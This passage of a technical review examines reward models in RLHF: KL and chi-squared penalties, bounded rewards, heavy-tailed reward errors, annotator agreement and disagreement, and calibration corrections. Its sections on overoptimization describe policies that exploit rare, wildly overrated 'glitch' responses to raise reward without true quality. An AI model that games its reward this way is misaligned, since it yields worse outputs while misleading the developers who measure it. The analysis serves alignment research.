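IPO limits the reward. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, leave the Bradley-Terry reward in place and strengthen the penalty. To the KL term they add one based on the chi-squared divergence, which is, up to constants, the policy's average value of z = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), the factor by which the policy has raised a response's probability. The best policy then satisfies

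gap / β = φ(z_A) − φ(z_B), with φ(z) = z + log z

With the KL penalty alone, φ(z) would be log z, and z could grow exponentially with the gap. The added z term makes the growth roughly linear. In the example with a 99.9% implied probability and a β of 0.5, the bad response becomes about 12 times as likely as before, reaching a probability of 0.1%, while the KL penalty alone would allow a factor of a million. With a β of 0.1, the bad response becomes 66 times as likely, reaching 0.7%, while the KL penalty alone would allow a factor of 10³⁰.

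The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence because a reward model is least reliable on responses that the reference policy rarely produces, since its training pairs come from that policy. Huang and colleagues prove that the reward model's average error under a new policy is at most, up to a constant factor, its error under the reference policy times the square root of one plus the divergence. The penalty therefore rises with the error that the policy could be exploiting.

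Their illustration needs no extreme confidence at all. A prompt has four possible responses:

- a baseline with true reward 0.5, which the reference policy produces half the time;
- an excellent response with reward 1 and a useless one with reward 0, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000;
- a filler with reward 0, which takes up the rest.

With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The reward model can then mix them up and give the useless response a reward of 1. That is only 0.5 above the baseline, which implies a 62% probability that the useless response is better. With β at 0.05, which Huang and colleagues describe as a standard setting for DPO, the KL-penalized policy produces the useless response 96% of the time. The policy with the added penalty produces it 0.5% of the time.

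Even with a stronger penalty, the gap still needs a bound. An infinite gap would push the losing response's probability to zero, so the method clips the gap during training. The guarantee also assumes that true rewards lie in a known range. Its bound on the policy's shortfall contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the width of that range. This factor is about 7 when R is 1 and about 22,000 when R is 5.

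Huang and colleagues compared the method with DPO on summarization, using a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. The figures are win rates against a common baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Epochs | With chi-squared penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, the difference is within the noise. The method's advantage is that little goes wrong when the penalty is too weak or training runs too long, which helps a developer who can't tell which settings are safe. The method includes both clipping and a new penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

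Another popular cautious addition to DPO, which rewards the policy for keeping the winning responses likely, has done less well. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model and measured a win rate of 5.5% against GPT-4, compared with 6.3% for plain DPO. It helped only when combined with corrections for wrong labels and for length. Huang and colleagues had earlier proved that it can also fail on their four-response problem.

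### What bounding cannot change

Any transformation that keeps the order of the scores, such as the rescaling that Gao and colleagues tried, leaves best-of-n selection on a prompt unchanged, even if it squeezes the scores into the range from 0 to 1. It therefore cannot correct a wrong ranking. In a KL-penalized policy it can weaken the effect of the mistake, but as β approaches zero the policy converges on the top-scoring response, whether or not the scores are bounded.

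Dividing every score by the same constant does even less, because the solution depends on the score only through score / β. Halving all the scores is the same as doubling β. In the first table, halving the gap behind the 99.9% row at a β of 0.5 gives the bad response a probability of 9.1%, the same as in the column for a β of 1. A common way to calibrate a classifier is to divide its outputs by a constant chosen on held-out data. Doing this to a reward model can make its probabilities accurate, but a developer who then tunes β has the same policies to choose from as before.

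### What a nonlinear bound does change

A nonlinear bound, such as passing each score through the logistic function, shrinks some gaps more than others. Suppose three responses to a prompt score 0, 2 and 10. The gap between the second and third is four times the gap between the first and second. The logistic function turns these scores into 0.50, 0.88 and 0.99995. The upper gap is now less than a third of the lower one, so the policy gains little by moving from the second response to the third.

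A bound also changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. The exact solution treats each prompt separately, but a real policy is one network, so an update that helps on one prompt can hurt on another. Suppose an update raises the score on one prompt from 5 to 8 and lowers it on another from 1 to −1. The total rises by 1, so training on raw scores favors the update. If the scores first pass through the logistic function, the gain is 0.006 and the loss is 0.46, so training disfavors the update. But this result depends on where zero lies, and Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. A bound on raw scores therefore needs a reference point for each prompt, such as the score of a comparison response. IPO already has one because its reward is the chance of beating a comparison response.

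The third change is to sums of rewards. Say one response scores 9 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, and another scores 2 for each. The first has the higher raw total, 5 to 4. If the developer bounds each reward before adding, the second has the higher total, 1.76 to 1.02. The ranking on each criterion is the same as before, but the ranking by total has reversed, so here a bound does affect best-of-n. It prevents a huge score on one criterion from making up for failure on another.

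### Rare, enormous errors

Nonlinear bounds matter most if a reward model occasionally gives an absurdly high score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward errors with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. It proves that a policy can then get an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, while its true quality is no better than the reference policy's.

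The policy behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time but, on rare occasions, produces a response that the reward model wildly overrates. If scores above t occur with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, raising the probability of a score above a million to 1 in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. With a higher threshold, the same gain requires even less divergence. If scores above t occurred with probability exp(−t) instead, gaining 10 this way would require a divergence of nearly 10, however high the threshold.

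Kwa and colleagues note that this construction fails if each response's reward is bounded, because a rare response can then add little to the average. Bounding only the average reward doesn't help, because the policy can still raise it with almost no penalty.

In a made-up example, half of a policy's responses are good, with a true quality and score of 1 each, and nearly all the rest are bad, with both at −1. One response in 10,000 is a glitch that scores 1,000 but has an average quality of 0. If the policy is optimized on the raw scores, good responses outnumber glitches only when the penalty β is above about 117, which is so strong that average quality stays below 0.01. If the scores first go through the logistic function, average quality reaches 0.43 with β at 0.5 and 0.98 with β at 0.1. With β at 0.02, it falls to almost zero because over 99% of the responses are glitches. Bounding the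 scores creates a range of penalties at which optimization works, but the developer still has to choose a penalty within that range.

This fits *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the work, which says that capping how much more likely any response can become still yields some true improvement under heavy-tailed errors. A reward between 0 and 1 imposes such a cap, since no response can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before. The cap is about 7 times when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 times when β is 0.1.

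Squeezing the scores does not help in the same way when responses are selected by rank. Kwa and colleagues also consider an optimizer that accepts only responses scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails than it does, the average quality of the accepted responses returns to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises. Squeezing the scores changes the threshold, but the same responses are accepted. In the made-up case, best-of-n with 7,000 draws picks a glitch about half the time, with or without the logistic function.

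The evidence so far suggests that real reward models don't have such tails. Kwa and colleagues scored random text with two open reward models, and ordinary chatbot responses with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normal, except for an ambiguous result for the larger model on random text. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and future reward models may behave differently.

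Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because real errors depend on quality, since the features that earn an undeserved high score also tend to make a response worse. Training on a reward model with such errors can make a policy's responses worse even if the model never gives an extreme score.

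## How often do people agree on which response is better?

If a reward model's probability is a forecast of the next annotator's choice, 99% is right only if 99 people in 100 would choose the same response. Early RLHF papers reported much less agreement. When Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers in 2020, two researchers comparing the same summaries agreed 73% of the time, and hired labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT in 2022, measured 73% agreement among the labelers who supplied their training data and 77% among a separate group who supplied none. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers choosing between replies in open-ended conversations agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

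### Ways of counting

These rates need a baseline, because two people flipping coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. If each response wins about half the time, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. When one answer is much more common than the other, kappa can be low even though people almost always agree. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how assistants use stored preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Kappa was 0 because annotators who accept nearly everything would agree that often by chance.

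The average majority share has the opposite weakness, since it looks high even when nobody agrees. Whichever side gets more votes counts as the majority, so four people flipping coins produce an average majority share of 69%, and three produce 75%. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports these averages for three sets of human comparisons:

- 63% for MultiPref, with four annotators per pair;
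- 74% for HelpSteer2, with 3.5 on average;
- 84% for the Reddit summaries that more than one person had judged, with 7.6 on average.

Only the Reddit figure is clearly above the 65% or so that coin flips would give with that many annotators. The MultiPref figure is below the coin-flip level, so it can't be a plain share of the votes cast. Tied votes probably count against the majority.

### Recent figures

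Agreement depends on who is judging and what they compare. In *TaP* (2025), three PhD students who were native Chinese speakers judged 300 pairs of responses and agreed with each other almost 80% of the time. Language models acting as annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. A developer who replaces human labels with AI labels will therefore see more agreement, but that may be because models with similar training share the same biases.

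The highest human agreement comes from an unusually easy comparison. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), 100 students from one university judged the same 400 pairs, each with an AI answer and a real answer from Zhihu, Quora or Reddit. When the students chose which answer they would like or endorse, the average kappa between two students was 0.67 to 0.76, depending on how the AI answers had been written, or roughly 84 to 89% raw agreement. The students had similar backgrounds, and the two answers differed enough in style that most students could usually tell which one a person had written.

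Agreement is much lower on open-ended prompts. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses to such prompts. Annotators often disagreed, and on some pairs their votes split almost evenly across all the options, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Open-ended prompts are common. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to help sort roughly 35,000 short English requests to chatbots, and three quarters of the requests allowed more than one good answer.

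People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of responses to their own ChatGPT queries for a second time after three days. They chose the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the overall figure could be off by about ten points either way, but it is still low enough to suggest that differences between people only partly explain why annotators disagree. The paper's reward model, tested only on "much better" pairs, predicted the user's choice 72.8% of the time, about as often as people repeated their own choice on such pairs.

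*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found the same problem in widely used RLHF datasets. The typical annotator's scores for very similar prompts and responses routinely differed by at least 15 points. Some of these differences may be justified, since the items were not identical.

### What an agreement rate does not settle

If a share p of people prefer response A, two people chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Very different sets of response pairs can produce an agreement rate of 73%.

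Two datasets can have the same agreement rate but justify different reward gaps. If every pair in a dataset splits people 84 to 16, two people agree 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of the time, and the justified reward gap is about 1.66 for every pair. If people are instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%, agreement is 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 0.5, which is also 73%, but the justified gap is infinite for the unanimous pairs and zero for the evenly split ones.

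A cap of 84% is exactly right for the uniform dataset. In the mixed dataset, a model that gives every favorite 84% is 16 points too low on the unanimous pairs and 34 points too high on the evenly split pairs. Lowering every prediction to 73% would make the model calibrated, since its favorites would win 73% of the votes overall, but it would still be off by at least 23 points on every pair.

The agreement rate doesn't determine how accurate a reward model can be. The best possible accuracy at predicting one annotator's choice is 84% in the uniform dataset and 73% in the mixed one, and for any other dataset with the same agreement rate it is between these two figures. A reward model with 73% accuracy might therefore be as accurate as possible, or it might have room to improve by up to 11 points.

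More votes per pair would tell the two datasets apart, but it takes more than three. This table shows how often all the annotators of a pair would agree:

| Annotators per pair | Uniform dataset | Mixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 53% |
| 10 | 17% | 46% |
| 25 | 1% | 46% |

Two people agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p) and three with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p), so datasets that match at two annotators must also match at three. With four annotators, a developer who has ten thousand pairs could tell the datasets apart, but still couldn't sort the individual pairs, because all four annotators would agree on one in eight of the coin-flip pairs.

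We can't tell from the Reddit summaries whether real data looks more like the uniform dataset or the mixed one. Their average majority share is 84%, which is what the uniform dataset would produce, but the mixed dataset would produce a similar share, about 81%, with seven or eight annotators per pair. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 votes per pair and found that the distribution of votes varied widely from pair to pair. This rules out a uniform split, at least for open-ended prompts.

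### Why annotators disagree

Developers usually publish one combined label per pair, which hides the disagreement. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained and released the individual judgments behind the datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four people compared the two responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. For each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, three to five people rated both responses from 1 to 5, and the difference between a person's two ratings served as their preference.

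A pair of responses is diverging if annotators preferred different responses, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are diverging. Agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes two judgments more the farther apart they are on the scale, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, so a developer who trained on it would have seen more consensus than the annotators showed.

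To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which reading of an unclear prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
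| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety of the content | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and defective output | 14% | 24% |

In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Neither is wrong, and the better one depends on how much the reader wants to read. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve things like length, complexity or how to interpret an unclear prompt, and that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than annotator error.

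The table is a more reliable guide to how the two responses differed than to why people chose differently. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts. When three of them labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the full set of causes was moderate (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). Most pairs of responses differ in length, so a careless click can easily look like a preference for brevity.

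### What reward models make of divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether reward models are less confident about pairs that people disagree on. They trained 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry models on each dataset, once on the majority's choice and once on every annotator's label as a separate example. The table gives the average probability each model assigned to the response it scored higher on held-out pairs.

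| Kind of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Diverging, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was as confident about diverging pairs as about agreed ones. Training on all labels lowered its confidence by 12 to 14 points on both kinds, so it became less confident overall without learning to tell them apart. A widely used 27-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork behaved similarly. It gave its preferred response an average probability of 84% on agreed pairs and still 76% on pairs that most annotators had called ties. A probability of 76% corresponds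 to a gap of about 1.2 between the two scores, whereas a tie would justify a gap near zero.

Equal confidence on agreed and diverging pairs is a failure of the model only if the text of a pair gives some clue that people will disagree about it. In the uniform dataset, four annotators would split on half of the pairs by chance alone, and no model could predict which half.

To test this, the researchers built reward models that predict a distribution for each response. One version predicts the mean and spread of a response's reward. It converts the difference between two rewards into probabilities that an annotator will call the pair a tie, a slight preference or a significant one, and is trained to match the annotators' labels. It flags a pair as divisive when the spreads are large compared with the difference between the means. Another version, for HelpSteer2, predicts the distribution of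 ratings from 1 to 5 and flags a response as divisive if both 1s and 5s are likely.

Detection is measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector ranks a randomly drawn diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly drawn agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Standard reward models, which can signal disagreement only through a small gap between the two responses' scores, ranged from 0.40 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The distributional models reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, about 0.16 higher than the standard models. Accuracy at picking the preferred response was unchanged at 66% on MultiPref, but on HelpSteer2 it was about two percentage points lower for the best detector.

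An AUROC above 0.5 means that disagreement is partly predictable from the text, which would be impossible in the uniform dataset. In the mixed dataset, a perfect detector would reach about 0.94 with four annotators per pair. The measured values are much closer to 0.5, either because real pairs differ less sharply from one another or because the detectors are still weak. Predictable disagreement also doesn't prove that people's tastes differ, since they may read long responses less carefully than short ones.

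Language models used as judges also tend to pick a winner when people disagree. With the judging prompt from the benchmark Arena-Hard, a judge declared a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed about which response was better, 73% of those where they agreed on a winner, and 43% of those they agreed were tied. Where annotators were divided over complying or refusing, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. For unclear prompts, a judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked the user to clarify.

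Zhang and colleagues also used their detector to find the 50 most divisive prompts in another benchmark, WildBench. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. A developer who used such judgments as training labels would teach a reward model to favor compliance confidently, even where people disagree about whether to comply.

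### Noise or taste

If dissent is mostly noise, a developer should remove it and train on the cleaned labels. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an annotator who considers a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random, for instance because they are tired or lack expertise. They cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, and earlier experiments in which noisier labels led to worse policies. On this view, a 73% agreement rate could mean that every pair has a right answer and each annotator gets it wrong 16% of the time. Enough votes would then justify near-certainty about the right answer, even though 16% of annotators would still choose the other response.

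Random guessing would have to be very common to explain so much disagreement. Since a random guess is wrong half the time, an error rate of 16% would mean that people guess on 32% of the pairs. Christiano and colleagues assumed guessing on only 10% of pairs, which would leave agreement at about 90%.

Another argument for following the majority is that a policy usually has to give one response, and the majority's favorite satisfies the most people. This practical argument holds even if the minority isn't mistaken.

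*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by contrast, argues that standard training wrongly treats annotators as if they all shared one value system. It trains reward models to reproduce vote shares instead of majority labels. Majority labels discard the evidence about how large the reward gap should be, and they let the same people be outvoted every time. If 60% of users prefer long answers, a policy trained on majority labels may give long answers to everyone. On highly contested or sensitive questions, though, the paper argues that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population.

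Asking the same person twice can help separate differences in taste from guessing, because someone with a settled taste will repeat a choice and someone who is guessing often won't. Liu and colleagues recommend such checks for monitoring annotators because the checks don't require a correct answer. Comparing annotators with an expert works poorly when the expert may have different tastes. On three of the four datasets Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal expert would need to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator to tell careful from careless work.

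In their model, a person repeats a choice with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ is the chance that even a careful annotator has no stable preference and in effect guesses. The 68% repeat rate for ChatGPT users implies that η(1 − δ) is 0.36. This fits people with perfectly stable preferences who paid attention to only 36% of the pairs. It fits equally well with people who were always careful but had no stable preference on 64% of them. A repeat test can therefore separate lasting taste from everything else, but it can't separate carelessness from indecision. Indecision seems likely to have played a large part here, because the participants were judging answers to their own questions.

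How much disagreement a reward model should reflect therefore depends on what "better" means. If the model is meant to predict the next person's choice, all disagreement counts, since that person may also be tired or undecided. If it is meant to predict what people consistently prefer, it should leave out disagreement that disappears when the same people are asked again, but keep stable differences between people.

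## Are reward models overconfident?

An early test suggested that reward models were not overconfident. In 2022, Bai and colleagues grouped held-out pairs of responses by reward gap and measured how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scoring response. For models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, these rates closely matched the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. The test conditions were favorable because the held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, and each label recorded one crowdworker's choice, which is the event that a Bradley-Terry probability predicts.

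In measurements from 2026, reward models' expected calibration error ranged from under 3% to almost 27%. Much of that range comes from researchers measuring different things.

### Results on benchmarks

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of attaching an interval to a reward model's scores:

- 20 small scoring networks on top of one fixed language model;
- eight sets of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a language model's weights;
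- one DPO-trained model, run 20 times with random parts of its final hidden state switched off;
- a single linear head, with a formula for how uncertain the training data leave its weights.

The reward models started from either Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models already trained on 26 million pairs. The test set was RewardBench, where each pair has a known better response. *RewardUQ* shows two cases in detail, Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 62,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. In both, the ECE was below 10% for all four methods, as it typically was in the other cases. But the researchers had first discarded settings with an ECE above 5% on UltraFeedback validation pairs, so a developer who tunes for accuracy alone may get worse calibration.

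The smaller models gave most pairs a probability near 50%, and their more certain predictions were slightly overconfident. *RewardUQ* also describes larger models as more overconfident, but on different evidence. It counts a prediction as confident when the intervals around the two responses' scores don't overlap, and its ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. This score improved less and less as models grew. Confident errors became rarer with size, but more slowly than confident correct predictions became common.

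Suppose using a larger model reduces errors from 20% of pairs to 10%, and confident errors from 5% of pairs to 4%. The share of errors that are confident then rises from 25% to 40%. Checking only low-confidence judgments would therefore catch a smaller share of the mistakes, even if the larger model's probabilities are as well calibrated as the smaller model's.

No method was best throughout. The starting model mattered more than the method, especially for the linear head, which can't change the hidden states it takes as input. The intervals did well on a separate test, which counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the predicted range. That test is lenient, since an interval from 0 to 100% would never count as an error.

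Ensembles also need a correction because scores have no fixed zero point. If one network scores two responses 5 and 3 and another scores them 15 and 13, both predict the same gap, but their scores for each response differ by 10. The uncertainty interval is therefore wide even though the networks agree about the gap. *RewardUQ* corrects this by adding a penalty that keeps scores centered on zero.

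Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, which asks a model to find the one correct response among four. They converted the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two options:

P(response i is best) = exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2)) + exp(r(3)) + exp(r(4)))

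The formula printed in the paper leaves out the exponentials, which would make sense only if its scores are already exponentiated.

Models with better calibration tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for math and for instructions with precise constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks quality better when quality comes in degrees than when one small error ruins a response.

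Some correlation between low accuracy and overconfidence would arise even if all models were equally confident. If two models give their preferred responses a 95% chance of being better on average, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, the first is overconfident by 5 points and the second by 25.

The size of the error also depends on Thies and colleagues' decision to pool the probabilities of all four responses. Suppose a model gives its top response a 97% probability of being correct and the other three 1% each, and the top response is correct 80% of the time. The model's probability for the top response is 17 points too high. Each of the other responses is correct 6.7% of the time, so their probabilities are 5.7 points too low. Averaging these errors over all four responses gives an ECE of 8.5%, half the error on the top response.

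The largest improvement comes from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026). Its reward model gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9 instead of producing one score. A second version also trains on labels that mark responses as bad (1–3), normal (4–6) or good (7–9). On RewardBench, the ECE was 26.7% for the baseline, 10.6% for the first version and 5.2% for the second, all with 32 billion parameters.

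These figures concern whether a response is bad, normal or good, not which of two responses is better. The baseline is listed as Qwen2.5-32B, a language model, so it was probably not a Bradley-Terry reward model. The best version had also trained on labels for the three categories that the test used. Adding those labels improved calibration about quality levels and raised the accuracy reported with the ECE from 81.0% to 90.9%, but accuracy at choosing the better response of a pair fell from 91.3% to 88.9%.

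The lowest figure is for *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a reward model trained on 186,000 chatbot responses. A language model inferred each user's satisfaction from the conversation that followed. On the normal-difficulty pairs of RM-Bench, WildReward had an ECE of 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. But before measuring, Peng and colleagues used half of the test data to fit a conversion from score gaps to probabilities. The result therefore shows how much error remained after this correction, not how overconfident the original scores were.

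WildReward was more accurate when the gap between its scores for two responses was larger. When Peng and colleagues kept only pairs with a gap above 0.2, on a scale from 1 to 4, about half the pairs remained and accuracy on them was 87%. Overall accuracy was 77% or 78%, depending on the model's size, so accuracy on the other half must have been 70% or a little less.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

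| Reward model | What it predicts | Adjustment before the test | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four methods in *RewardUQ* | Better of two responses | Settings selected for low ECE on other pairs | Typically below 10% |
| Rating model | Quality level of one response | None reported | 10.6% |
| Rating model with quality labels | Quality level of one response | None reported | 5.2% |
| WildReward | Better of two responses | Gaps rescaled on half of the data | 2.8% |
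| ArmoRM | Better of two responses | Gaps rescaled on half of the data | 8.8% |

These benchmarks also treat one answer as definitely better, so their labels resemble majority votes more than individual annotators' choices. A model can get a low ECE on them by being nearly certain and nearly always right, but that is little evidence of how well calibrated it is on pairs people disagree about.

Binning hides errors at high confidence in particular. With ten bins of equal width, all probabilities from 90% to 100% fall into one bin. Suppose a model assigns 91% to half of the pairs in that bin and is right on 99% of them, and assigns 99.9% to the other half and is right on 92%. The average prediction and the average accuracy are both about 95.5%, so the bin adds almost nothing to the ECE. Yet the model is less accurate on the pairs it is more certain about, and a KL-penalized policy amplifies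 the reward gaps in those pairs most. To check predictions of 99.9%, a developer needs a separate bin for them with several thousand pairs.

### Pairs without a clear winner

The evidence for overconfidence is stronger outside these benchmarks. The Nvidia model that Xu and Kankanhalli tested was at least 21 points too confident on pairs where it gave one response at least a 90% chance of being better. Skywork's reward model, on average, clearly favored one response even in pairs that most annotators called ties.

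Jiang and colleagues studied how reward models score responses that people disagree about. Their annotators compared pairs of responses and also rated 750 responses to 50 open-ended prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, with 25 ratings per response. The researchers scored the same responses with six reward models that rank near the top of RewardBench and correlated the scores with the average human ratings. The correlation was lower among responses with similar average ratings, and also among those that annotators disagreed about most. The pairwise comparisons gave the same result.

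Jiang and colleagues describe this as poor calibration, but a correlation doesn't measure confidence. Multiplying all the scores by ten would make every probability far more extreme without changing the correlation. A correlation also falls when the human ratings vary less, even if the model's errors are no larger. If ratings and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.71, but it drops to 0.45 among responses whose ratings vary only half as much. This probably explains part of the drop, since average ratings are likely to vary less among heavily disputed responses, where an even split pulls the average toward the middle.

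Their concern about training doesn't depend on the size of the drop. When people like two responses equally on average, a reward model that scores them differently teaches the policy to favor one for no good reason. The justified gap is then close to zero, so even a small scoring error can produce unwarranted confidence.

### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

A developer can correct a trained reward model's probabilities without retraining it, using held-out pairs with known labels. Temperature scaling divides every gap by the same number T:

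P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / T)

The developer picks the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out pairs. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. If a model predicts 95% on pairs where people agree with it only 80% of the time, a T of 2.1 lowers the prediction to 80%. But the same T lowers a prediction of 73% to 62%, even if 73% was right.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, in σ(a · gap + b). For preferences, b should be zero, because swapping the two responses has to turn a probability of 70% into 30%. With b at zero, Platt scaling is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1/a. Peng and colleagues kept both numbers, which makes sense if they were predicting the chance of being correct from the size of the gap, ignoring its direction.

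Histogram binning replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. If responses given an 80% to 90% chance of winning won 72% of the time, every prediction in that range becomes 72%. This can correct errors that a single temperature can't, but the new probabilities may not fit any set of scores. Suppose the score gaps from A to B and from B to C are both 1, so the gap from A to C is 2. If binning changes the probabilities from 73% and 88% to 70% and 75%, the two smaller gaps become 0.85 each, which add up to 1.7, but the gap from A to C becomes 1.1. Policy training needs a score for each response, so it can't use these probabilities directly.

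Temperature scaling divides by a positive constant, so it leaves every ranking unchanged, as does Platt scaling when a is positive and b is zero. Histogram binning can reverse a preference only if the responses the model prefers in a bin lose more often than they win. It then reverses every pair in the bin, including those the model had ranked correctly.

A reward model's probabilities can matter little in policy training. Peng and colleagues drew eight responses to each prompt, took the highest- and lowest-scoring as a preference pair, and trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. The policy averaged 62.6% over six benchmarks when WildReward scored the responses and 60.4% when ArmoRM did. WildReward also had the lower calibration error, but this procedure uses only the order of the scores, so the gain must have come from better rankings.

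### Which labels to correct toward

How well a correction works depends on the labels used to fit it. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a toy problem with three groups of data points. Annotators are unanimous about two groups and split 70 to 30 over the third. The researchers used majority labels both to train a small network and to fit the corrections. They then measured the ECE twice, once against majority labels and once against labels drawn at random from the annotators' votes.

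| Correction | ECE against majority labels | ECE against individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

Every correction improved the network's results on the usual measure but made it worse at predicting an annotator's label. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which widens all gaps between scores by about 60%. In the divided group, the more popular label wins every majority vote, so the correction pushed its probability toward 100% when it should have been 70%. Most of the remaining error was in that group.

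On real data, fitting to majority labels reduced calibration error, but fitting to vote shares reduced it further. Tao and colleagues used about 3,100 items from a language task with 100 human judgments each, half for fitting and half for testing. Temperature scaling on majority labels lowered a RoBERTa classifier's ECE against individual judgments from 27.8% to 10.6%, while temperature scaling on vote shares lowered it to 3.2%. A more flexible method that chose a separate temperature for each item, but was still fitted to majority labels, left an ECE of 11.4%.

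A single randomly chosen judgment per item worked as well as all 100, with an ECE of 2.8%. This is because the expected log loss on a random judgment equals the log loss on the vote shares, so with enough items both lead to the same temperature. The models were classifiers, but the argument also applies to reward models because they use the same loss. A developer who wants probabilities that match vote shares can therefore fit a temperature with one vote per held-out pair, as long as nobody has replaced that vote with the majority's choice.

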